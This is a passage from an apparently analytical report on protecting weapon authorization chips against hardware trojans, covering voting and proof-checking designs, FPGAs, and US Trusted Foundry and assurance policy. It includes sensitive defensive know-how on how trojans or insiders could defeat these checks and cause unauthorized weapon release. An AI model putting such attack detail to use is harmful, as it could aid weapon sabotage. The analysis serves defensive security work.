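*Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a design meant to avoid the slow calculation with shares. The chips run the original circuit unchanged, so the design also works with existing chips. A tester first runs some of the chips a random number of times, up to $T$, and checks the answers. In use, the master sends each input to several chips, compares their answers and shuts the system down if they disagree. The chips that receive the same input are chosen at random, so if a code permanently switches one chip to bad behaviour, that chip will soon disagree with one that never received the code.

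They proved the method secure with 12 copies of the circuit and conjecture that two are enough. Either the master will almost certainly detect the trojans, or the fraction of wrong answers will be at most about $1/T$. No design of this kind can do much better, because a trojan that responds to one input in a million, chosen in advance by the attacker, has a 37 percent chance of surviving a million random tests.

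The proof assumes that inputs are random and independent, but an enemy chooses the orders it sends to a weapon. If the attacker has put the same cheat code into all 12 copies, a forged order containing the code makes all 12 accept, so the master detects no disagreement and the weapon fires. Even one wrong answer in a million is too many if the enemy can choose which answer is wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind generating random bits, where an occasional wrong value does little harm.

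The method would be better at finding time bombs in a set of verifiers. But the master can only respond to a disagreement by stopping, and the attacker may have wanted a false refusal.

### Checking a proof of every answer

Proof-checking needs only one untrusted chip. Wahby, Howald and others proposed the approach in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), and Chakraborty and colleagues summarise it. The chip returns its answer with a short mathematical proof that it calculated the answer correctly. The master checks the proof and passes on the answer only if the proof is valid. A trojan can stop the system by making the chip produce a bad proof, but it has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong answer past the master. The chip needs no testing beforehand, and the guarantee does not expire after a set number of uses.

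Bronchain and colleagues note that the master has to be more complex than in testing amplification. The buyer must trust all of the master, so it would be sensible to have a trusted foundry make it, even if that foundry has only an older, slower process. This makes sense when the calculation is too large for the older process but the proof is easy to check there.

Signature verification is probably not such a calculation. El-Hadedy and Hwu's checker takes 214,186 clock cycles. Their FPGA ran at about 300 million cycles a second, but a chip running at a tenth of that speed would still finish in about 7 milliseconds, and one running at a hundredth in about 71. Very few orders are urgent enough for that delay to matter. If the trusted foundry can make a chip large enough for the whole checker, the weapon maker can have it built there and do without the untrusted chip and the proof.

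A signature is already a short, easily checked proof. Proving that the signature is valid would add a second proof, and the circuit that checked it might be as large as the signature checker. Proof-checking could be more useful if the weapon also had to do a much larger calculation before acting, such as comparing a camera image with the target in the order. The proof would show that the chip ran the program correctly, but not that the program had recognised the right target.

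*Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) presents a much smaller checker for weapons that verify signatures in software. It sits between the processor and its memory. When someone installs a program, the checker stores a few check bits for each instruction, and it raises an alarm if the processor later fetches an instruction that does not match. It uses 72 of an FPGA's basic logic blocks, compared with 15,314 for the processor in the experiment. The researchers simulated 10,000 random trojan activations for each test program and report that a combination of two checking codes detected every one.

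That result is weak evidence of how the checker would perform against a careful attacker. The check bits involve no secret, so an attacker could look for a malicious instruction with the same check bits as the original. The checker also cannot detect a trojan that lets the processor fetch the right instructions and then changes the result of the signature check. Palumbo and Salvador assume that the design team and the foundry are honest and that only the supplier of a bought-in block is malicious. A weapon maker worried about the foundry would have to have the checker made elsewhere.

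### FPGAs as a way to hide the design

Running the signature checker on an FPGA hides its purpose from the foundry, because no wire is assigned to carry the accept signal until the weapon maker loads a configuration. Rekhi and colleagues attribute the designer's advantage to knowledge of the chip's internals, which a foundry making blank FPGAs lacks. The weapon maker can also place the checker differently in each batch of weapons, so an enemy who captures a weapon from one batch learns less about the others.

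The foundry can still tamper with the parts of the FPGA that are the same for every customer, especially the circuit that loads the configuration. A trojan there could let an attacker load a different signature checker, and whoever built the trojan would not need to know anything about the original. The ProASIC3 shows how much damage a hidden path to the configuration could do. A foundry could also design a trojan to detect a widely sold signature checker as it loads, though varying the checker's layout should make that harder.

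An FPGA also requires the weapon maker to trust the configuration file and everyone who handles it. Design software, often from the company that sells the chip, generates that file from the engineers' code. Altered software could add a bypass to the checker. A depot worker could load the wrong file, or an attacker could steal the key that protects updates. The weapon maker is therefore better protected from the foundry but depends more on its software supplier and its own staff.

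A signature checker on an FPGA holds only a public key, so a weapon maker could let technicians read its configuration and compare it with a known good copy before every mission. Companies normally block such reading to keep their designs secret. The comparison would catch a wrong file or a crude substitution, but not a trojan in the FPGA that reports the original configuration while running another, or a bypass that was already in the good copy.

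Putting all three verifiers on one FPGA would defeat much of the purpose of voting, because they would share a power supply and a loading circuit, and one trojan could affect all of them. Sharing a chip also creates new ways to trigger a trojan. Semiconductor Engineering reports an attack on FPGAs that cloud customers share, in which a remote attacker lowers the supply voltage to activate a trojan hidden in a victim's design. Three FPGAs from different makers, each with its own power supply, would be much safer. The FPGAs in Bronchain and colleagues' prototype cost about $17 each, so the chips themselves would add little to the price of most weapons.

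### The circuit that counts the votes

When these designs control a weapon, some component has to turn the verifiers' answers into a physical action. Myst avoids this problem because it produces a digital signature, which the recipient can check for completeness. A rocket motor has no such check and will start if enough current reaches it.

The circuit that combines the votes can be very simple. If all three verifiers must accept, it is a single gate that gives a yes only when its three inputs $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all yes. If two are enough, it computes

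$$(A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and } C) \text{ or } (C \text{ and } A),$$

which takes four gates. *The Path to Fault- and Intrusion-Resilient Manycore Systems on a Chip* (2023) recommends anchoring a resilient system on small pieces of hardware that are easy to design and verify, and a circuit of four gates is about as small as such a piece can be.

A technician can test all eight combinations of three inputs in seconds, but if the gates are inside a packaged chip, the test does not rule out a trojan. Even the simplest logic chip has room for a hidden counter or antenna, and a chip containing one would pass the test until the trojan acted. The designer could instead use separate transistors or relays, which are large enough for an inspector to see and cheap enough that the inspector can open many of them.

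A designer can use relays to combine the verifiers' votes in the wiring, so that no single component makes the final decision. If three switches are wired in series on the release line and each verifier controls one, current flows only when all three accept. For a two-out-of-three vote, the line splits into three branches with two switches each, one branch for every pair of verifiers. In this version, if verifier $A$'s switch sticks closed in the branch it shares with $B$, then $B$ can release the weapon alone. Technicians need to test every switch separately, because a weapon with this fault would still respond correctly to genuine orders.

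The votes must also refer to the same order. If one verifier's yes to a genuine order still counts when a forged order arrives, the attacker needs one fewer compromised verifier. Each yes should therefore expire after a short time.

A bare yes also does not specify what the weapon may do, so an untrusted flight computer that reads the target from the order could wait for a valid permission to attack one place and then steer to another. To prevent that, the verifiers have to send the text of the order with their votes, and the trusted circuit has to compare the texts and send the agreed version to the guidance system. The circuit has to be larger to do this, but Bronchain and colleagues needed the equivalent of only about 100 gates to take a bit-by-bit vote among eight groups, so a circuit for three verifiers could still be small enough to inspect thoroughly. The weapon maker would also have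 to trust the guidance system to follow the agreed text.

No arrangement of verifiers protects the wire between the last switch and the motor or fuze, where a depot technician could connect another power source.

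## What the Trusted Foundry and data-based assurance programmes achieved

Most designs that tolerate an untrusted chip still contain one small part the owner has to trust, such as the circuit that counts the votes. The US Department of Defense has tried two ways to get chips it can trust. Under Trusted Foundry, which began in 2004, it buys custom chips from suppliers whose staff and buildings have security clearances. Under the later microelectronics quantifiable assurance (MQA) approach, reviewers look for signs of tampering in the records that design software and chip factories produce. Trusted Foundry made custom chips cheaper and easier for the military to get, but there is little public evidence that either approach keeps trojans out.

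### Why the military bought from IBM instead of building a factory

In 2002, during a slump in the chip industry, companies seemed to be planning nearly all their new advanced factories outside the United States. Congress wanted to know whether the military should have its own factory. The Department of Defense passed the question to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises it on technology, and the institute recommended against building one. Cohen (2007) explains this advice in *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*. As a rule of thumb, a chip factory needs annual revenue of three times what it cost to build, so a $5 billion factory needs $15 billion a year. The department and its contractors were buying only $3 billion to $5 billion worth of chips of all kinds each year.

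Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) had found a cheaper arrangement. IBM would make the agency's chips in a commercial factory, and the agency would pay for an agreed amount even if it used less. The institute liked the plan but wanted it to serve the whole department.

*A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that in 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Department of Defense and the NSA founded Trusted Foundry in response, according to the National Academies. In January 2004 the NSA opened the Trusted Access Program Office to manage the IBM contract, and the department told programmes with the greatest need for reliability to have their custom chips made through a trusted foundry service.

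The office saved money by putting about 15 designs on each shared wafer, so that customers split the cost of a production run. In fiscal 2006 it organised 13 of these wafers and handled more than $100 million of business, and it estimated its savings at over $160 million compared with ordinary prices. Cohen called the programme a success as a business approach, though his own institute had recommended it. Shared wafers would suit an authorization chip, which a military needs in small numbers. But these figures measure price and access, not whether anyone had tampered with the chips.

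### IBM's sale and the contract of 2023

The department soon depended on IBM for all its advanced trusted chips. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, warned that the department had no overall plan for its chip supply and dealt with problems only as they came up. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told Congress on behalf of GAO that little had changed. By August 2014 the department had 64 accredited suppliers, including 15 besides IBM that could make chips. Industry officials told GAO that customers hardly used the other chipmakers, mainly because those companies lacked IBM's technology.

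In October 2014 IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, and the two companies completed the deal in July 2015. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, according to the Air Force's chief scientist, Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. GlobalFoundries is headquartered in the United States, but its main investor was a fund owned by the United Arab Emirates government. US regulators approved the sale, and the department transferred the IBM contract to the company's American arm. Mak reported that the department had no near-term alternative.

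GlobalFoundries then decided in 2018 to stop developing processes finer than 12 nanometres. That October, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the department could soon lose its only source of the most advanced trusted chips and had no plan for that.

This loss would hardly affect an authorization chip, because an older process is fast enough for checking signatures. The greater danger is that the chip's factory will stop offering the older process while the weapon is still in service. Mak points out that commercial chip makers adopt new processes quickly and have no reason to support old technology, while the military keeps weapons for decades.

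In September 2023 the department gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract. GlobalFoundries (2023) puts the ceiling at $3.1 billion and the initial award at $17.3 million, so the department initially committed less than 1 percent of the maximum. IBM held the original contract until 2015, so the 2023 contract cannot be the third ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries, as Munoz describes it in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*.

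### What accreditation covers and what the rule leaves out

The NSA had handed the programme over to the department by 2016, and DMEA now runs it. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists the services it accredits: design, combining orders, broking, mask making, fabrication, further processing of finished wafers, packaging and testing. An accredited supplier must track who has custody of the chips, protect them from tampering and reverse engineering, and give reasonable assurance that supplies will continue. Its staff and buildings need security clearances. GlobalFoundries' American factories hold the highest grade, Category 1A.

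Instruction 5200.44, a department-wide order that dates from 2012, requires programmes to use an accredited supplier when they buy custom chips for the systems it covers. Custom chips are those designed, manufactured or tailored for a particular military use. According to Blessing, since February 2024 a programme has needed approval from the head of its service or agency to use a supplier outside the trusted group.

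The rule does not cover COTS parts, which are most of what the military buys. Coleman found that the vast majority of the department's chip purchases bypass the trusted supply chain, including some custom chips. Cohen partly defended this gap in 2007, arguing that an attacker can more easily target a custom chip because it has few uses and few people test it, whereas millions of customers use an ordinary memory chip. He suggested that the military buy commercial chips anonymously, so that sellers would not know which ones to tamper with. Anonymous buying would make a planted trojan less likely, but it would not keep out the used and re-marked chips that reached US aircraft through the open market.

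The programme also leaves gaps in the supply chain for the custom chips themselves. By 2007 most packaging had moved abroad, and Cohen argued that it made little sense to buy a trusted chip and then send it to a foreign company for packaging. DMEA does accredit packaging plants, but production of the circuit boards that hold the chips was moving abroad too.

Official accounts disagree about what accreditation achieves. The Department of Defense claimed in its fiscal 2006 budget papers that the Trusted Foundry process assured the integrity of custom chips from design to delivery. DMEA still claims to assure both integrity and confidentiality. Coleman concludes that the programme mainly keeps classified information from unauthorized people. The programme relies on good commercial practice to keep the chips unaltered, but does not check whether they have been altered. She adds that one can reasonably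 assume, but not prove, that cleared staff have not sabotaged production.

If Coleman is right, Trusted Foundry mostly provides secrecy, which an authorization chip needs far less than integrity because it checks orders against a public key. The clearances still have some value, since a vetted employee is probably harder to recruit for sabotage. Secrecy also helps a little, because a saboteur needs to know which of a factory's many chips is going into a weapon.

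### How quantifiable assurance works

Quantifiable assurance grew out of a problem with satellite navigation. The military wanted new GPS receivers that could use an encrypted signal, but no accredited supplier could make a chip that met the requirements. Pentagon officials refused to exempt the programme from the accreditation rule. The programme then listed the ways someone could tamper with the chip and proposed a safeguard for each, and the Pentagon approved the plan as a pilot. The designers added the specifically military features only after manufacture, so the factory never saw them. Coleman reports that it took more than two years to get access to the technology.

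The same method would work for an authorization chip. A foundry could make a general-purpose signature checker, and a secure workshop could add the commander's public key later. The foundry would then have less reason to think the chip was meant for a weapon, but whoever loaded the key would have to be trustworthy.

Under this method, companies hand over records from each stage of a chip's design and manufacture, and independent reviewers search the records for anomalies. The companies already keep most of these records for their own quality control.

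| Stage | Records | What could point to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The design text and the results of tests on it | Logic that no requirement explains |
| Bought-in blocks | Test files for each block | A block in the layout with no matching file |
| Layout | Output of the design software | Cells or wires that do not match the list of gates |
| Mask making | The position of each pattern on the mask | A pattern in an unexpected place |
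| Fabrication | The time and process settings at each step | An unexplained delay, or a batch that the factory treated differently |
| Delivery | The number of chips made | More chips than the customer ordered |

Coleman gives delays, unusual treatment and overproduction as examples of warning signs, and the others follow from the kinds of records collected. A delay could have given someone time to tamper with the batch, but it could also mean that a machine broke down, so reviewers would need to compare several records before drawing a conclusion. An enemy could study extra chips, or a dealer could sell them as clones, though overproduction is not in itself sabotage.

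The reviewers work for the government or its contractors, not for the foundry. According to Gudger (2015), the department set up the Joint Federated Assurance Center to coordinate work on hardware and software assurance. The center has laboratories that can examine chips. The reviewers report a chip's remaining risks rather than passing or failing it, and the office in charge of the weapon decides whether to accept those risks.

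Data-based assurance depends on companies being willing to share data. The GPS receiver programme required its contractors to deliver the complete design, but licences and confidentiality agreements kept some important bought-in blocks out of the files, so the government could not fully rebuild and check the design. If the missing block were a signature checker, reviewers would have a thorough record of everything except the part that accepts or rejects an authorization. A weapon maker can avoid this by writing its own checker from the public standard, or by buying one only if it comes with the full design text and the right to show it to reviewers.

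### What the RAMP pilots tested

The department tried the method on real chips in its Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP) programme, with Microsoft as the lead contractor. Engineers at BAE Systems and Raytheon designed three chips: a processor for spacecraft, a chip with both digital and analogue circuits, and a digital radio component. They began in November 2021 and sent the designs to the factories in December 2022. Intel made two of the chips and GlobalFoundries made the third, and both companies had finished by May 2023.

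The companies delivered the data the government asked for, all of which they already recorded in their normal work except the country of origin. Coleman reports that the pilot uncovered inconsistencies, gaps in the design data and vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed. But people had to compile the data by hand, each company used its own format, and reviewers had trouble finding small problems in such large files. The method also treated every threat as equally serious. About four full-time staff ran this pilot and another one.

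The RAMP pilot tested only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance, and it did not cover packaging, FPGAs or COTS parts. Coleman's review describes no trial in which someone secretly altered a chip to see whether the reviewers would notice. The Bochum researchers ran such a trial using photographs with 40 planted changes, so their method has a known detection rate. The RAMP pilot showed that companies can collect and hand over the data, but it did not establish how often the data would reveal a trojan.

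### The Air Force review of 2023

In July 2022 a congressional committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist to review the effort. The department had told its inspector general that it could not plan a move to quantifiable assurance until someone proved that the method was at least as protective as Trusted Foundry. The committee feared that no security method could meet that test, especially since nobody had proved how well Trusted Foundry worked.

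Coleman assembled 27 experts from government, weapon makers, chip companies and universities. They held four meetings, heard public and classified briefings, and agreed on a joint report in August 2023. Some had a stake in the outcome, including people from Microsoft, which was leading RAMP, and from Intel, which made two of RAMP's chips and wanted military business. GlobalFoundries briefed the panel but had no seat on it.

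The panel rejected the word "quantifiable" because it found that assurance "cannot be measured or quantified", though people can judge it from evidence and analysis. That criticism applies to any claim that a particular process makes a chip 99 percent trustworthy, and to the probabilities used for systems with several signature checkers. Those probabilities are useful for comparing designs but do not measure how trustworthy any real chip is.

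The panel said that the department needed both Trusted Foundry, which relies on trusting people, and quantifiable assurance, which relies on trusting data. A modern factory is so automated that it already records almost everything, so security clearances for its staff would cost a lot and add little. An old factory with little automation has few records to check, so the department has to trust the staff. The panel proposed treating each programme as an extra layer on top of normal commercial production. A weapon programme could order the layers it needed for integrity, export control or classified work.

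Nobody seems to know what the layer for classified work would cost. The panel heard estimates from $200 million to $5 billion and said they were not credible without proper analysis. It also knew of no military programme that had made chips to reduce risk regardless of cost, which suggests that an authorization chip would have to compete for money with everything else in the weapon.

The most disputed part of the review is its ranking of the stages at which someone could interfere with a custom chip.

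| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the programme |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the programme |
| Mask making | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing the finished chip | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and loading software | High | Depends on the programme |

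The panel thought an undetected alteration would have serious consequences at any of these stages, so the differences in the middle column reflect how likely it thought an alteration was at each stage. It concluded that the department had spent most of its effort on the factory, where the risk is lowest, and very little on the stages with the highest risk. It advised against prioritizing extra protection for masks and wafers.

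The high rating for packaging makes sense for an authorization chip. The chip outputs its decision through a pin, and someone at a packaging plant could add a small component that drives that pin without understanding the circuit. An X-ray would probably show the extra component, so this is also one of the cheaper risks to reduce.

### Whether the foundry is the weak point

Much of the academic work treats foundries as a serious threat. Sisejkovic and colleagues rated foundries and outside design houses as the greatest threat, and several teams showed how one dishonest foundry employee could tamper with a finished layout. Coleman's panel, by contrast, thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip or its manufacturing process without detection.

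The two sides are largely answering different questions. The researchers assume that the attacker already has the layout and permission to change it, and they show that a trojan can then fit and work. But Perez and Pagliarini, and Yang and colleagues with A2, inserted their trojans before sending the layouts to the factory. The factory received the altered layouts as the customer's order, so the experiments did not test whether its controls would have caught an employee making the change.

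The panel assumed that those controls work. It judged how likely an attacker was to get through at the newest factories, where machines handle the wafers and the company guards its customers' designs closely. Its public report cites no experiment to support this judgement. The RAMP reviewers were still studying the manufacturing data when the panel reported, and the threat briefings were classified. The panel may have had good evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

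Factory records can show that a batch waited too long or went through a machine with the wrong settings, but not that someone changed the layout file before the masks were made. The factory will print the altered design in the usual way, and every later record will look normal. To catch the change, a reviewer has to compare the mask data with the file the customer sent. Foundries routinely adjust layouts so that they print correctly, so the two files will differ even without tampering. The comparison is possible, but it takes special software and the foundry's cooperation.

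Researchers disagree about whether the factory is the main danger. Rekhi and colleagues agree with the Air Force panel that a malicious designer is more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. A weapon maker should therefore probably spend money on checking the design first.

But the panel's low rating for fabrication does not apply to most authorization chips, because the review concentrated on processes of about 12 nanometres and finer. A signature checker can use an older process, which a trusted supplier is more likely to offer. Many older factories have less automation, so by the panel's account their records would add little assurance. A weapon maker that chose an older process would have to rely on cleared staff and on opening finished chips.

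The review's strictest level of integrity includes an independent check of the design before manufacture and a physical examination of the finished chip by a government laboratory. The review also recommends negative testing, which means giving a chip inputs it should refuse. For an authorization chip, those inputs are forged orders.

### The 2025 instruction and the routes it allows

Current policy follows the panel's view that evidence matters more than a number. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), instruction 5200.50, took effect on 27 June 2025. It uses the term "evidence-based assurance" and defines trusted chips as ones that work as intended and have no exploitable weaknesses, deliberate or accidental. Because the definition does not include secrecy, it is close to what an authorization chip needs.

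The instruction lets a service or agency meet its needs by using an accredited supplier, relying on evidence-based assurance, following another risk-based method that its head has approved, or combining these. Custom chips must still come from an accredited supplier when one is available. Blessing sees the main aim as giving programmes more options when no trusted supplier can do the job.

Programmes must consider evidence that includes their plans for bought-in designs, the chip's security features, test results, precautions against counterfeits and any use of an accredited supplier. The instruction sets no minimum for how much evidence is enough, so two programmes could examine the same authorization chip and reach different decisions. A programme that was late or over budget would have a reason to accept less evidence. The panel had recommended a standards board and a single office to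 take charge of chip assurance, but the instruction sets up neither.

The form of the authorization chip determines how these rules apply to it.

| Form of the chip | Must the supplier be accredited? | Data-based checks | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Yes, when one is available | Tried at the lowest level in RAMP | Accreditation does not verify that the chip is unaltered |
| FPGA | Not for the blank chip | Planned, with separate guidance | The configuration and the people who load it |
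| COTS part | No | None planned as of 2023 | Almost no view of how the maker designed or made it |

The rules protect an ASIC the most. The weapon maker would normally have it made by an accredited foundry, and could also choose an accredited packaging plant and test house. The weapon maker could also use the data-based checks more easily than most customers. Companies usually resist sharing design data because it contains valuable secrets, but a signature checker written from a public standard contains few, so the weapon maker could give the whole design to several independent teams and have each look for trojans.

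An FPGA is a blank commercial chip that is given a custom configuration. The accreditation rule doesn't apply to the blank chip because it is a commercial product, and the review uses commercially available FPGAs as an example of its lowest level of integrity, which relies on normal commercial practice. The Joint Federated Assurance Center has developed levels of assurance for FPGAs with the help of an NSA team. Coleman names this guidance and the GPS programme as the two models for quantifiable assurance, but RAMP did not test the guidance.

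Using an FPGA therefore moves much of the risk to design and configuration. The panel rated both as high risks, but the military and its contractors control these stages. The weapon maker can decide who writes, checks and loads the configuration, whereas it has little influence over a commercial foundry.

A COTS part, such as a cheap microcontroller that checks signatures in software, gets the least protection. As of 2023 the department was developing quantifiable assurance for custom chips and FPGAs but not for other commercial parts, the largest group it buys. The weapon maker would have to rely on the rules against counterfeits, its own tests and perhaps anonymous buying. Wide use may make the silicon an unlikely target for a trojan, but it does not protect the software, which is specific to the weapon.

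### Money, contracts and domestic production in 2026

US spending has gone mainly towards making chips in the country. According to GAO, the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and expand US chip factories. In 2024 the department awarded Intel $3 billion of CHIPS Act money for Secure Enclave, a programme meant to supply the advanced chips that GlobalFoundries no longer develops.

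In July 2026 Intel completed a defence-backed prototype programme connected with its advanced 18A process, according to *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, 2026). This was probably RAMP-C, under which the department hired Intel in 2021 to provide commercial foundry services. RAMP-C is separate from the RAMP programme. Completing a prototype programme does not amount to accreditation, and in 2023 Coleman found no plan to accredit any process finer than 12 nanometres.

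DMEA is also trying to reduce its dependence on one supplier. Jamison (2026) reports in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* that DMEA invited foundries to bid by 27 July 2026 for a group of long-term contracts worth up to $500 million in total. Bidders must run working factories in the continental United States and offer several manufacturing processes. DMEA can add suppliers later. Having several suppliers would help a weapon maker that needed a second source for its authorization chip or wanted to buy several verifiers from different foundries.

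The department's budget for trusted and assured microelectronics has fallen from its peak. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* shows spending of $147 million in 2018 and $688 million in 2024. Congress provided $537 million for 2025, and the department asked for $512 million for 2026, about a quarter less than it spent in 2024. The money also pays for packaging technology, radiation-resistant chips and training, so the figures do not show how much goes to finding trojans.

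Progress is less certain on packaging, one of the stages the Air Force panel considered most exposed. GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards under its advanced packaging programme. An authorization chip can use ordinary packaging, but a weapon maker would have less choice if fewer new plants were built in the country. The National Academies had already concluded that the Defense Department's two assurance programmes did not form a comprehensive approach.

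Moving production to the United States makes it easier for the government to inspect a factory and harder for a foreign state to pressure its owner. It does not remove the threat from a dishonest employee, who is the attacker in most of the academic papers, and it does not verify the design.

For authorization chips, the supply of older processes probably matters more than any advanced factory. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* describes accredited factories in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont, and says the company is bringing a low-power 40-nanometre process to New York. In July 2026 the Department of War (2026), the name the Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025, announced $16 million for BAE Systems to restore its trusted line of radiation-resistant 45-nanometre custom chips. The chips are for missiles, spacecraft and strategic weapons, and without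 them some programmes would have to redesign and requalify their systems.

The Bochum results at 40 and 65 nanometres suggest that a physical inspection of a 45-nanometre authorization chip would have a fair chance of working, provided the designer leaves out look-alike cells. The weapon maker would have to arrange the inspection itself, because the accreditation does not include it.
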